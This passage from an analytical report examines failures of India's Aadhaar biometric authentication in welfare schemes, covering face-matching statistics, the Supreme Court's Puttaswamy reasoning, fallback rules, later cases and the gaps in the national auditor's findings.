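By June 2026, 97.87% of people eligible for the take-home ration had completed e-KYC and face matching, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The number of people on the list also changed, which affects how to read that percentage.

| | 5 August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 49.1 million | 43.7 million |
| Matched | 36.9 million | 42.8 million |
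| Not matched | 12.2 million | 0.9 million |
| Share matched | 75.12% | 97.87% |

The number of matched people rose by 5.9 million, but the list shrank by 5.4 million. If the list had stayed the same length, the 42.8 million matches would have been 87% of it. It may have shrunk for innocent reasons. Children grow too old for the scheme, women stop nursing, and the June figure covers only "active" beneficiaries, which may be a narrower group. But workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted 100% on the dashboard and told them to replace women who kept failing with others who could pass. Officials in the rural job scheme faced the same temptation when they had targets for linking Aadhaar numbers. The ministry could settle the matter by publishing why names left the list.

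Critics have also used a misleading number. Madhukalya reported in *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* that 27.9 million beneficiaries, or 52.68%, had received food through the face system by December 2025. Rizwan concluded that the system had locked out nearly half. However, 27.9 million is 59% of the 47.3 million beneficiaries in the same report, so the percentage must be based on a different total. A missing scan also doesn't prove that someone was refused food. Some people may have received it without a scan, and some centres had none to give. In Jharkhand, many centres had received no supplies for two months, but women still had to come and be scanned to keep their places.

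In 2026 two MPs from the opposition Congress party, Mansoor Ali Khan and Priyanka Gandhi Vadra, asked the ministry how many people had received their food late or not at all because of failed checks. The ministry replied with the 97.87% figure and said that the app can match faces offline, that a woman who cannot come can nominate someone to collect for her, and that there is a helpline. Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir* confirms that the ministry gave no figures for failed checks or denied food.

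Offline matching helps where there is no network, and a nominee helps a woman who is too ill to travel. Neither is meant for a woman who comes to the centre but whose face does not match. In February 2026, a ministry update let workers upload another document, such as a voter card, for pregnant and nursing women in this group, with a supervisor's approval. Rizwan objects that the workaround still relies on face recognition. By the time of the update, unions of childcare workers had challenged the face checks in the Bombay High Court.

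### Has UIDAI tested face matching on different groups?

UIDAI does not appear to have published any test of face matching by age, sex, skin tone or region. Its guide recommends the method for old and disabled people but gives only one success rate for everyone. Tyagi notes that in many studies, face recognition has worked better for lighter-skinned men than for other groups. Researchers in India have tested commercial face recognition tools on Indian faces, according to Biometric Update's *India trials biometric boarding*, but those results may not hold for UIDAI's software.

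In the ministry's state figures for June 2026, the three states with the lowest matching rates were Arunachal Pradesh (74.99%), Sikkim (78.54%) and Nagaland (88.92%). All three are in the north-east, where many people's features differ from those common in the rest of India. The cause could be software trained on too few north-eastern faces, but it could also be poor phone coverage in the mountains or a slow start by the state governments. The gap between Karnataka (99.94%) and Kerala (90.91%) probably has more to do with administration than with differences in people's faces.

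To separate these causes, a tester would have to run pairs of photographs of the same people directly through the matching software, without the phones and networks. UIDAI may already have suitable pairs, if it keeps the old photograph when someone updates it. It could then report how the false non-match rate rises with the age of the photograph, and whether it rises faster for women, old people or residents of particular states. Comparing rates by skin tone would take more work, because UIDAI does not record skin tone and someone would have to label a sample of the photographs.

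## What does Indian law require when authentication fails, and is it followed?

Indian law does not allow officials to refuse an entitled person a benefit because authentication failed. The Supreme Court said so in 2018, and the government has since repeated it to Parliament. In practice, a person whose scan fails still depends on the same shop or office to find another way to serve them.

### Section 7 and the fallback rules

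Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act, in the version the Court considered in 2018, let the central government or a state make authentication a condition for any centrally funded subsidy, benefit or service. The government could also accept proof that someone had an Aadhaar number or had applied for one. It uses this power by issuing notifications for particular schemes, and had issued about 139 by 2018. The Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian advocacy group, dates the PDS notification to 8 February 2017.

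Section 7 ends with an exception that requires the government to offer another workable means of identification to anyone who does not have an Aadhaar number. Taken literally, this protects Gudiya Kumari, the wheelchair user in Rajasthan who cannot enrol, though she has gone without her pension since 2022. It does not mention people such as Ghisi Devi, who has a number but whose fingers are too bent for a scanner.

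Regulation 14(i) of UIDAI's authentication regulations requires every requesting entity to have a backup way of identifying people. UIDAI issued a circular on exceptions on 24 October 2017, 26 days after Santoshi Kumari died in Jharkhand. The Cabinet Secretariat issued detailed instructions on 19 December, which also covered auditing the exceptions. In August 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told Parliament that the Act itself requires organisations to inform people of alternatives and forbids them to deny a service to anyone who refuses authentication or cannot complete it.

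UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court in March 2018 that a person whose authentication fails should be entered in an exception register, receive the benefit, and only then have to update their Aadhaar details, according to Scroll.in's *100% Aadhaar authentication is not possible*. If Sunita's fingerprints failed at a shop that followed this procedure, the dealer would write her name in the register, give her the rice the same day, and tell her where to have her fingers scanned again.

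UIDAI also gave the judges a list of possible fallbacks: authentication by another family member, an iris scan, a one-time password, a face check combined with another method, and a procedure that does not use Aadhaar authentication. Only the last would help a widow who lives alone, has worn fingers and damaged eyes, and owns no phone. UIDAI leaves each department to set up and monitor that procedure. When the petitioners asked whether anyone made surprise visits to check the exception registers, UIDAI cited the regulation and the December circular but did not mention any visits.

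### What does the 99.76% measure?

The leading ruling on authentication errors is the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018). Puttaswamy, a retired judge, filed the first petition in 2012. Four of the five judges upheld the Aadhaar Act with some limits. Justice A. K. Sikri wrote the majority opinion for himself and two others, and Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented.

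The petitioners argued that biometric matching is probabilistic, so it will sometimes reject the right person, who may then lose a benefit that the constitutional rights to equality and life protect. Starting from UIDAI's own claim of 99.76% accuracy, they said that even a failure rate of 0.232% would affect 2.76 million of the more than 1.1 billion people enrolled.

The majority drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure. The judges wrote that if the Court shelved Aadhaar because of a 0.232% failure rate, 99.76% of beneficiaries would suffer.

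It is unclear what the 99.76% measures. The judges called it "biometric accuracy" and treated the 0.232% as a rate of authentication failure, but they did not explain what UIDAI had tested, on whom or when. The petitioners multiplied the rate by the number of people enrolled, which would make sense if it were the share of people who could not enrol or could never authenticate, but not if it were the share of scans that failed. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Accuracy of 99.76% leaves 0.24%, not 0.232%, and 0.232% of 1.1 billion is 2.55 million, so the petitioners must have assumed about 1.19 billion people to get 2.76 million.

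The judgment contains several other figures for the reliability of Aadhaar's biometrics, all from UIDAI.

| Figure in the judgment | What it counts | Failures it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Over 99.86% accuracy | Not explained, but it matches UIDAI's 2012 result for enrolment | Under 0.14% |
| 99.76% accuracy | Unclear | 0.232%, or 2.76 million people |
| Over 98% able to authenticate | People in UIDAI's trials, by fingerprint, iris or both | Up to 2%, or 22 million of 1.1 billion people |
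| 6.00% failure | People who had used a fingerprint | 37 million people |
| 8.54% failure | People who had used an iris scan | 927,000 people |

The last three come from UIDAI's answers to the petitioners' lawyers, which the majority opinion reproduces in full about 200 pages before it discusses exclusion. The fingerprint failure rate is about 26 times the rate the majority relied on, and it represents 13 times as many people.

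If 6% of people fail with a fingerprint and 8.54% of those also fail with an iris scan, then 0.51% (0.06 × 0.0854) have no working biometric. That is more than twice the 0.232% figure, which may have been meant to count only these people. The comparison is inconclusive because UIDAI did not say whether the people it counted as failures succeeded on another day. Still, the judges had figures that pointed to a much larger problem, and they did not explain why they relied on the 0.232% instead.

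UIDAI also mistakenly told the Court that authentication was not really probabilistic, since it compares a person with a single record. A one-to-one check still depends on a matching threshold.

### How well does the majority's reasoning hold up?

The majority first answered the petitioners that the law already provided a fallback. The government's lawyers argued that Section 7 does not deprive anyone of a benefit when authentication fails, and that people may then prove their identity in other ways. The Attorney General cited the October 2017 circular, and the judges wrote that this "takes care of the problem".

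The petitioners had submitted evidence that it did not. Usha Ramanathan, a legal researcher, lists some of it in Frontline's *Plethora of plaints* (2018): statements from food-rights campaigners in Karnataka, Jharkhand and Rajasthan, and from people with leprosy in Andhra Pradesh. Because the government disputed such studies, the majority called them disputed questions of fact and said it would be difficult to strike down an Act of Parliament on the basis of untested material.

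The judges insisted that no one "rightfully entitled" may lose a benefit because their fingerprints have changed or an iris scan fails. They recorded the Attorney General's promise that this would not happen, and said it "would be appropriate" to add a rule on other ways to prove identity. They then closed the case, and their directions on failed authentication included no deadline, no order to count refusals and no penalty for officials who turn people away.

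The opinion is weakest where it claims that 99.76% of beneficiaries would suffer without Aadhaar. The judges needed to compare how many people went without benefits under each system. Instead, they assumed that everyone Aadhaar served would otherwise get nothing, although people had collected rations with paper cards for decades. They could have seen this problem without the Jharkhand experiment, whose results came out after the judgment. In that experiment, 85% of households received something each month in areas still using paper, compared with about 83% where shops checked fingerprints.

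The judges also suggested that some of the 0.232% might have failed while using Aadhaar for something other than welfare. But the UIDAI slide that The Quint reported showed authentication getting worse for government services while improving for private ones, which suggests that the problem was with welfare.

The majority was also wrong about how often people have to authenticate. It wrote that most benefits required a single verification, that a few required one each year, and that only the fertiliser subsidy required one every time. But ration shops in Jharkhand were checking a fingerprint at every collection. At the majority's own failure rate, someone who authenticates once has a 0.232% chance of failing, while someone who authenticates every month has a 2.7% chance of failing at least once in a year if failures are random (1 − 0.99768¹² ≈ 0.027). If the same people fail every time, the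 share of people affected stays at 0.232%, but they lose their food every month.

The judges would not rely on the field studies because nobody had tested them, but they accepted the 99.76% figure, which nobody had tested in court either. Their reason was that the petitioners had argued from the same number. That is a weak reason, since a lawyer can adopt an opponent's figure to show that even it leads to a bad result, and other petitioners had obtained the rates of 6% and 8.54% by asking. Ramanathan points out that the Court could have had the reports of exclusion investigated, as it had done in many other cases.

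The majority was similarly trusting of the government's claims about leakage. The Attorney General cited many reports, including a 2005 Planning Commission estimate that 16.67% of ration grain leaked through ghost cards. These reports are good evidence that leakage was a problem, but most of them measured it before shops had fingerprint scanners, so they cannot show that scanners would reduce it. A 2012 cost-benefit analysis of Aadhaar simply assumed that paying wages into Aadhaar-enabled bank accounts would prevent leakage of 5% in the rural job scheme.

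The best defence of the majority is that the judges had to decide whether the Aadhaar Act was valid, not whether Jharkhand ran its ration shops well. When some officials disobey rules that require them to serve everyone, the usual remedy is to enforce the rules. The evidence was also hard to judge. According to Ifri's paper, the Supreme Court is both the first court to hear the facts and the last court of appeal in public interest cases, and it works from written statements without the tools of a trial court. The government's concern about leakage was also serious, because when a dealer sells ration grain on the open market, poor families go without it.

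This is a good argument for leaving the Act in place, but not for closing the case without finding out whether the fallback described in the circulars was available in practice. If the judges could not tell whether people were losing food, they could have upheld the Act and ordered the government to count those who were.

The same judges demanded stronger evidence from the government on bank accounts. They struck down the rule requiring people to link their accounts to Aadhaar, partly because the penalty, a frozen account, deprives a person of property. Ramanathan contrasts this with their reliance on official assurances about welfare. It is hard to see why freezing an account should require stronger evidence than blocking a ration card.

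### Chandrachud's dissent

Justice Chandrachud would have struck down the Act. "Constitutional guarantees cannot be compromised by vicissitudes of technology," he said in court, according to The Wire. He drew on state records of high failure rates and, as Bar and Bench reported, wrote that the meeting of technology and basic rights "cannot be oblivious to social reality". He objected to making a right depend on a probability. The government owes Sunita her grain because she is poor and entitled to it, whether or not a score reaches a threshold.

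Every way of identifying people produces errors, as paper cards did, so a rule that no system may ever fail anyone would leave India with no system at all. But the dissent can support a more modest rule, that the government, rather than the beneficiary, should bear the consequences of an error. If the scanner cannot recognise Sunita, she gets her rice and the government accepts a small risk that she is an impostor.

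In the Smartcard experiment in Andhra Pradesh, leakage fell despite a generous override. This is evidence against a worry officials may have, that such a rule would make the check useless because a cheat could always pretend that a scan had failed.

The majority also said that no entitled person may be denied benefits, so the two sides were closer on the principle than the result suggests. They disagreed about whether a government promise was enough, given evidence that officials were already turning people away.

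A dissent has no legal force, though a larger group of judges could take it up later. The Supreme Court Observer records that the Court dismissed petitions asking it to review the judgment.

### Later cases

Santoshi Kumari's mother, Koili Devi, petitioned the Supreme Court in January 2018, together with Santoshi's sister, the People's Union for Civil Liberties and a food-rights activist from Jharkhand. They asked for an independent investigation of starvation deaths, the restoration of all cancelled ration cards, and compensation for Santoshi's death, according to Right to Food and Nutrition. The Human Rights Law Network, whose lawyers filed the petition, reports in *Starvation deaths* that in March 2018 the Court told them to send a copy to the central government's agencies.

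The case then moved slowly. In December 2019 the Court asked every state to respond to the allegations of starvation. In March 2021 the judges called the cancellations serious and gave the central government four weeks to reply, according to The Week's *Cancellation of 3 crore ration cards due to non-linking of Aadhaar serious* (2021). The two sides disagreed about whether the Court had already asked for that reply. The Court appears not to have issued a final judgment, nearly nine years after the family filed its petition.

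The government's lawyer denied that the central government had cancelled the cards. Business Insider India reported that he also told the petitioners to go to the relevant High Court, the top court of a state. This argument has some merit, since states issue and cancel ration cards, and a High Court can examine one state's records more easily. But Koili Devi's lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, told DW that people had died of starvation in at least 10 to 15 states. Campaigners would have to repeat the same case in each one, which the family of a dead child would struggle to do.

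Courts have acted more quickly in narrower cases. In April 2022 the Supreme Court criticised Telangana for cancelling over 1.9 million ration cards as bogus without warning the holders, hearing them or visiting their homes, according to WebJosh's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for ‘en masse’ cancellation*. The judges described basic nutrition through the PDS as a statutory right. The state should therefore have to warn and hear anyone on a ration list before taking that right away.

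An Orissa High Court order (2022) shows how ration shops can depart from state policy. In July 2020 the state of Odisha wrote to district officials about people with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card, and its lawyer told the court that the letter protected their rations. In March 2022 the state assured the court that nobody would lose rations for lack of a link. But dealers said they had stopped giving people rice because of a government order on linking Aadhaar numbers to bank passbooks. The dealers may have misunderstood the order, or they may have wanted an excuse to keep the rice. Either way, they were withholding rice almost two years after the letter.

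The Supreme Court returned to biometric checks in April 2025, in *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*. Prasun had survived an acid attack and could not complete a bank's identity check because it required her to blink. The Court treated access to digital services as part of the right to life and ordered changes to digital identity checks, including ways to pass a liveness test without blinking. The ruling mainly concerned banks, telecom companies and their regulators. But the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a government pension, because a pensioner who fails the check cannot try another provider, as a bank customer can.

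Unions of childcare workers have gone to the Bombay High Court over the face checks in the child-nutrition programme, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. The unions could make two arguments under existing law. I-CONnect's *Automating Exclusion* points out that the National Food Security Act of 2013 gives pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children a right to free meals. In 2018, the Supreme Court's majority also said that no child may lose a welfare benefit for failing to produce an Aadhaar number, and that officials must accept other documents instead. Under the face checks, a child under six can lose food because the app does not recognise the mother. The ministry can answer that it now allows workers to upload another document for women who do not match, so the case may depend on whether workers do this in practice.

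### What changed in 2026

The government made two exceptions to biometric checks in 2026 and extended the checks to a fuel that most households use.

In August it gave a one-time exemption to farmers in Madhya Pradesh. The state was buying two kinds of lentils, moong and urad, at a guaranteed price, and some farmers could not sell because their fingerprints kept failing. IANS's *Centre relaxes PSS procurement norms for MP farmers facing Aadhaar biometric failures* (2026), a news agency report, sets out the procedure:

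1. The farmer comes to the buying centre and uses up every permitted attempt at authentication.
2. Officials verify the farmer's identity and take a photograph.
3. The farmer nominates a representative, whom officials approve online.
4. The representative passes a one-time password check, a biometric check and a photograph check.
5. The government pays the farmer's own bank account.

The exemption helped people who would otherwise have lost a sale, and its last step is a good protection against fraud. But the representative seems unnecessary, because by the second step an official has met the farmer and confirmed his identity, which was the purpose of the fingerprint. The representative is there because the software can't proceed without a readable fingerprint, and a farmer who has nobody to bring gets no help. A minister had to grant this exemption eight years after the Supreme Court held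 that nobody may lose a benefit over a failed scan, and it covered only two crops in one state for one season.

On 1 October the government began requiring people to pass biometric authentication once to get subsidised cooking gas. Those who do not must pay the market price. The subsidy was worth about 210 rupees on a standard cylinder in September, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026), so a family that uses six cylinders a year would lose about 1,260 rupees. Gas companies had been urging customers to authenticate since October 2023, which gave them much more warning than the nine days in Jharkhand.

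About 90% of customers had authenticated by 19 September. IANS reported that 274.3 million had authenticated, which would leave about 31 million who had not. Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026) gave 274.3 million as the total number of customers, of whom 89.9% had authenticated, which would leave about 28 million. Some of the remaining customers may be duplicates or businesses using household gas, which the government wants to stop, and others may be people whose fingerprints do not work. The announcement, as IANS reported it, offered market-price gas to customers who "do not wish" to authenticate but no exception for those who try and fail. If no such exception exists, the rule conflicts with what the Supreme Court held and with what the ministry told Parliament in 2025.

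On 14 October the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment issued a notification on Aadhaar checks that provides for alternative documents when someone has no Aadhaar number and for a procedure when biometrics fail. The Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that the notification stressed keeping eligible people from losing benefits. This is closer to what the Supreme Court asked for, since it gives people a written rule to cite. How much it helps them will depend on whether the clerk who sees the failed scan knows about it.

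Two weeks later another minister proposed to move away from Aadhaar. On 30 October Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the minister for village councils, announced that a new scheme would identify people by biometrics and voter ID number because, he said, local centres could make an Aadhaar card for anyone in five minutes (Choubey, 2026, *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now*). After protests from the opposition, he said on 6 November that the voter ID would be used in addition to Aadhaar (IANS, 2026, *Rahul Gandhi, Rajiv Ranjan Singh engage in war of words*). There was no formal order by 16 November.

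Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act allows the government to require Aadhaar but does not oblige it to, and the government's lawyers described it to the Supreme Court as "only an enabling provision". E. A. S. Sarma, a former finance ministry official, therefore went too far when he called the proposal a violation of the Act in Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026).

The practical objection is stronger, because requiring a voter ID as well as Aadhaar would exclude more people. Suppose that in a village of 1,000 people, 30 cannot pass an Aadhaar check and another 50 are not on the voter roll. Nobody would lose out if officials accepted a voter ID as a fallback, but 80 people would if they required both. Governance Now reports that a revision of the electoral rolls has removed about 130 million names. Many of those people may have died or moved, but anyone removed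 by mistake could lose a benefit as well as a vote. Children and non-citizen residents cannot have a voter ID.

### Does the fallback work?

The fallback works in some places and for some people. Many families send another member to the shop, and one-time passwords help those with a registered phone. But there are too many documented failures to assume that the legal guarantee is met in practice. Jharkhand gave dealers no override when it introduced fingerprint checks, and Rajasthan removed the one it had. *Aadhaar Failures* notes that it is not obvious how people who enrolled under the biometric exception, because they had no usable fingers or eyes, are supposed to authenticate when they collect a benefit. It describes one woman, Dukhni Devi, who had been waiting 13 months since handing in her paperwork.

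Defenders of Aadhaar accept that people are turned away but blame others. ThePrint's *Aadhaar authentication failure in Supreme Court is a fake issue* holds state agencies responsible, not the biometric platform. Much of the evidence supports this, since matching software doesn't cause a clerk's typing error or a dealer's lie. But the government chose to make these agencies check Aadhaar before handing out food, so it should have made sure they could handle failed checks. Dividing the work this way also lets each party blame another. UIDAI says fallbacks are the department's job, the central government says states cancel the cards, and the dealer blames the machine.

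Dealers have their own reasons to avoid the fallback. Under a rule like Jharkhand's reconciliation, a dealer who serves Sunita without a scan may have to make up the loss himself. An inspector may also suspect that an entry in the exception register is fraudulent, and some will be. The dealer loses nothing by sending her home unless she complains and someone listens.

### What can a refused person do?

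A government that limits a basic right normally has to justify the limit in court. The Supreme Court majority held the Indian government to that standard on linking bank accounts to Aadhaar. But on failed authentication, it required the petitioners to prove that people were losing benefits, and it rejected their claim partly because the government denied that this was happening.

At the ration shop, too, the burden of proof is on the beneficiary. To complain, Sunita has to show that she came, that the scan failed and that she left without rice. She has a right to see her own authentication record, which would help her show that the scan failed. It would not prove that she wanted rice or that the dealer refused her, because UIDAI does not record what a check is for. If her name never appeared on the device, there would be no record, because no authentication would have been attempted.

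She would also have to act quickly, because the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let UIDAI archive authentication data for five years and set a limit of six months. The limit protects people against surveillance, but it also destroys evidence that a refused person might need. Koili Devi's case had been running for more than three years when the Court gave the central government four weeks to reply.

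In 2018, the Aadhaar Act offered little recourse to a person denied grain after a failed scan, because only UIDAI could start a prosecution under it. The Supreme Court majority said that victims should be able to do so too, but a dealer who ignores the fallback has not necessarily committed a crime. The National Food Security Act is more useful. Under it, she can complain to a district grievance officer and then to a state food commission, and the state owes people an allowance if it does not supply their grain. But she has to know about the allowance to claim it, and it may be paid months after she needed the food.

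The last resort for someone wrongly refused rations is the High Court. A petition in Odisha won a clear commitment from the state, but it dated from 2020 and the commitment came only in March 2022. Few people could afford a lawyer to recover rations worth about 600 rupees a month, and those who lose them are usually the poorest, so most wrongful refusals probably never reach a court.

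## Who has audited Aadhaar, and what could they not see?

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India has examined UIDAI in depth once, and several parliamentary committees have questioned it since. None of them counted how many people lost a benefit because an authentication check failed. The audit covered UIDAI's own work, which ends when its server returns a yes or no. The auditors could not get much of what they asked for even about that work.

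### What the auditors set out to check

The 2021 report is a performance audit, which examines how well a public body does its job and whether it follows its own rules. It covers April 2014 to March 2019, with some figures updated to March 2021, and reached Parliament in April 2022. The auditors read files at UIDAI's headquarters, its technology centre in Bengaluru and seven of its eight regional offices.

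The auditors asked whether UIDAI had adequate regulations, whether enrolment and authentication worked efficiently and lawfully, and whether UIDAI monitored its computer systems, managed its contracts properly and dealt with complaints. A woman who leaves a ration shop without grain might show up in such an audit as a failed transaction or a complaint, but none of these five questions required the auditors to find out whether she ate. That was a fair limit for an audit of UIDAI alone, which does not hand out grain, but it means the report can't show how many people Aadhaar excluded.

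The auditors also worried more about people having two numbers than about people having none. By March 2019 UIDAI had spent 3.1 billion rupees issuing 114.8 million numbers to children under five without taking their biometrics, and the auditors objected that nobody could be sure these numbers were unique. They also noted that by November 2019 UIDAI had deactivated about 4.1 million numbers because the holders had not updated their biometrics. They worried that these children might enrol again and get a second number, but did not report whether any child had lost a benefit in the meantime.

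### Duplicates, bad scans and paid updates

By November 2019, UIDAI had cancelled 475,000 duplicate numbers, about 145 for every day since 2010 and about 1 in 2,600 of the numbers it had issued. The true total is higher, because UIDAI can cancel only the duplicates that someone finds. UIDAI told the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that de-duplication was 99.9% accurate, though slightly less so for people with poor biometrics, and that an automatic "self-cleaning" system looked for duplicates. It did not tell the auditors how often the system ran or how many duplicates it caught. The system was missing some, because residents had reported 5,388 cases of multiple numbers in five years at the Bengaluru regional office alone.

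Bengaluru's records also included cases in which UIDAI had issued numbers to different people using the same biometric data. At least one person in each case must have a stranger's scans stored under their number, and will fail fingerprint checks however clear their own fingerprints are.

The auditors' strongest criticism of enrolment concerned "forced capture" and the updates that holders later paid for. Holders made 22.3 million of these voluntary updates in 2018–19, which would have cost them about 1.1 billion rupees at UIDAI's fee of 50 rupees each. UIDAI doubled the fee in May 2020.

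The high number of updates supports the auditors' view that many original scans were bad and many authentications were failing, but it can't show how many, because people had other reasons to update. Some may have wanted a newer photograph, and others had worn or injured their fingers since enrolling. UIDAI itself said that adults' fingerprints change with their work. Its recommendation that adults renew their biometrics every ten years can't explain the updates, because in 2018–19 nobody had yet held a number that long. UIDAI accepted the auditors' observations and said it would promote iris and face checks.

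The auditors advised UIDAI to reconsider the fee for updating biometrics, since UIDAI could not show that a failure was the holder's fault. The advice is sound, but a free update is little help to someone whose fingerprints scan no better the second time.

### The error targets that UIDAI missed

The most important finding about authentication is in the chapter on contracts, where the Comptroller and Auditor General of India reports that authentication regularly missed its targets for both the false non-match rate and the false match rate. The targets were set in the contract of HCL Infosystems, UIDAI's main contractor, which selected the three companies that supplied the matching software. The misses were large enough to incur a 2% penalty every quarter. UIDAI's own technology centre recommended penalties of 132.9 million rupees for the period up to January 2019, but UIDAI never imposed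 them.

The reason it gave was that the contract capped total penalties at 20% of the quarterly fee, and HCL had already reached the cap because of other failings. Suppose the fee is 100 million rupees and the penalties for other failings come to 22% of it. HCL pays 20 million. If the software also misses its error targets, the total rises to 24%, but HCL still pays 20 million. HCL therefore had no financial reason to reject fewer genuine people.

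The software companies had no reason either. In November 2016, UIDAI had agreed that if it waived a penalty for HCL, HCL would waive it for the software companies. UIDAI told the auditors that it was claiming the money in arbitration. It had also hired three new software companies directly, on contracts with penalties for errors.

The finding that the software missed its false non-match target is hard to reconcile with UIDAI's statement that it could not tell why authentications failed. To know this, UIDAI or HCL must have had some way of estimating how often the software rejected the right person, perhaps by running test scans from known people. The auditors published neither the targets nor the results. Those figures could help separate the software's errors from failures caused by dead connections and mistyped numbers, which the published failure rates combine.

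### What blocked the auditors

UIDAI said it had not analysed failed authentications because it lacked location data. But even without locations, it could have compared failures by age. It could probably also have compared them by scanner model, since from April 2018 it accepted biometrics only from registered scanners, which transmit an identifier. It also gave the auditors no basis for its claim that fingerprint success rates had improved.

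UIDAI generally supplied what the Comptroller and Auditor General of India requested, though often late, and the auditors thanked it for its cooperation. But the auditors could not get files on information security, details of authentications, customers' complaints, or the audit reports on enrolment centres and on the organisations that use Aadhaar. UIDAI said it had trouble providing data from before July 2016, when it became a statutory body. That explains some gaps in the early years but not the missing files from 2018.

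There is also reason to doubt the complaint totals that UIDAI did provide. Complaints about authentication rose from 1,965 in 2014–15 to 446,269 in 2018–19. UIDAI reported resolving exactly as many as it received that year, and its received and resolved totals for complaints about enrolment and updates also match exactly. Since it had begun the year with thousands of open cases, someone may have copied one column into the other. The central system also left out complaints that people made directly to regional offices.

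Even the 2018–19 figure is only about one complaint for every 24,000 authentications, so few of the people whose authentication fails can have complained to UIDAI. Someone refused rice is more likely to argue with the ration dealer than to complain to UIDAI.

UIDAI's rules also require every organisation that uses authentication to have its systems audited once a year. Only 2 of 223 did so in 2015–16, and 106 of 204 in 2018–19. UIDAI itself audited eight organisations in 2018–19, and it accepted the auditors' advice to cover every organisation within three years. These audits mainly test whether an organisation's systems are secure, so a food department could pass one even if its shops turned away everyone with worn fingerprints.

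The same is true of the checks that UIDAI runs on itself. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, said that an outside agency oversees governance, risk, compliance and performance, and that UIDAI's applications undergo continuous security tests. A database of this size needs such tests to find flaws that an attacker could exploit, but they can't detect when the software wrongly rejects a pensioner.

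UIDAI accepted all of the auditors' recommendations in October 2020, including one to analyse failed authentications. It does not appear to have published any such analysis.

### Two sets of records that nobody joins

In March 2026 the Ministry of Electronics & IT told Parliament that UIDAI does not collect or keep any information about the purpose of an authentication. When Sunita's fingerprint fails at the ration shop, UIDAI can see that a scan did not match, but not that she had come for rice. The state's food department can see whether the dealer recorded a sale on her card, but it would have to ask Sunita how much rice she took home.

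| Record | Who has it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match result | UIDAI | Whether the scan matched | What the person came for, and whether they got it |
| Sale on the shop's device | State food department | How much grain the dealer recorded | How much the household received |
| Beneficiary list | State food department | Who may collect, and whose name is gone | Whether a deletion was right |
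| Household's own account | The household | What it received | Why a scan failed |

No official body appears to have linked UIDAI's match results to the schemes' benefit records across the whole country. UIDAI can therefore report hundreds of millions of failed scans, and a food department can report millions of ration cards with no sales, but neither knows how many people went without rations because a scan failed.

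Keeping the records apart protects people's privacy. The Press Information Bureau's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026) lists "purpose-agnostic authentication" and limits on data retention among the safeguards for holders. Banerjee (2026), in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, points out that India uses one permanent number as a common key for banking, telecoms, tax and welfare. If UIDAI recorded the purpose of every check, any official who could read its log could see when a person drew money, bought a phone connection, collected food or claimed a disability pension. Auditors should therefore not ask UIDAI to record why each check was made.

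UIDAI can count failures by the organisation that sent the request, without knowing what any one request was for. It already has data of this kind, which the Comptroller and Auditor General of India used to work out that banks and telecom companies accounted for 5.98 billion of the 6.37 billion e-KYC checks up to March 2019. A similar count for state food departments would give a failure rate for ration shops and reveal nothing about any individual. The rate would be rough where one department uses Aadhaar for several purposes.

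An auditor could find out who went without grain by joining the records inside the food department, which sends the authentication requests and records the sales. Suppose 10,000 households in an area hold cards, and 400 of them had a failed scan last month. The department's records show that 340 of the 400 later collected grain, perhaps after another try or by sending a relative. The auditor visits the other 60 to ask what happened. She also visits a sample of households with recorded sales, in case the dealer took their fingerprints and kept the grain. Finally, she visits a sample of households whose names officials have deleted, since they could not attempt a scan. She publishes only the totals, and UIDAI learns nothing new about anyone.

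A list of people who failed a scan and got no food is sensitive, so the department would have to control who sees it. But the first step is already technically possible in at least one state, because Rajasthan's data centre can break down its unpublished records by department and cause of failure.

Governments already compare records to find people who should not receive benefits. Delhi used tax records to cancel ration cards. In September 2026, the central government flagged 262,000 of its own employees in ration records as possibly ineligible, according to Hindustan Times' *PDS checks* (2026). UIDAI told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it is also signing agreements for organisations to send it details of Aadhaar holders who have died. These checks may all be justified, but a government that compares records to remove people from a list can hardly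 claim that privacy prevents it from comparing them to find people it has wrongly turned away.

### What Parliament has asked since

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which follows up the official auditor's reports, questioned UIDAI about this one on 17 July 2025, more than three years after Parliament received it. Joy reports in *Parliament panel urges UIDAI to review data security breach* that MPs told officials several people were not getting benefits because their biometrics did not match. The officials replied that face recognition was now in use and promised to look into the matter. The committee's firmest request, however, was for a "scientific scrutiny" of the central database after reports of data leaks.

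Its members also disagreed about which error was worse. PTI (2025) reported that some MPs from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party worried that ineligible people were obtaining Aadhaar numbers and using them to claim benefits. Both errors can happen at once, and evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

The committee does not appear to have published a report on UIDAI as of early December 2026. Its chair, K. C. Venugopal, presented its 34th and 35th reports on other subjects, including a national social assistance programme, according to Lok Sabha's *Presentation of 34th and 35th Reports of the Public Accounts Committee*. Hindustan Times' *At PAC conference, Satheesan spotlights audit reports ‘out of constitutional purview’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he asked the official auditor to concentrate on vital welfare programmes and complained that they were being neglected.

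In March 2026 the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology called for "efficiency audits" of UIDAI to identify ways to save money. UIDAI had said it needed 22.7 billion rupees for the year and received 5.7 billion. ThePrint's *As UIDAI’s budget falls to a fourth of funds sought* (2026) noted that UIDAI's allocation had fallen from 11.1 billion in 2022–23. The committee also asked UIDAI to publish reports on how it spends its funds, but these would not show how many people it fails to recognise.

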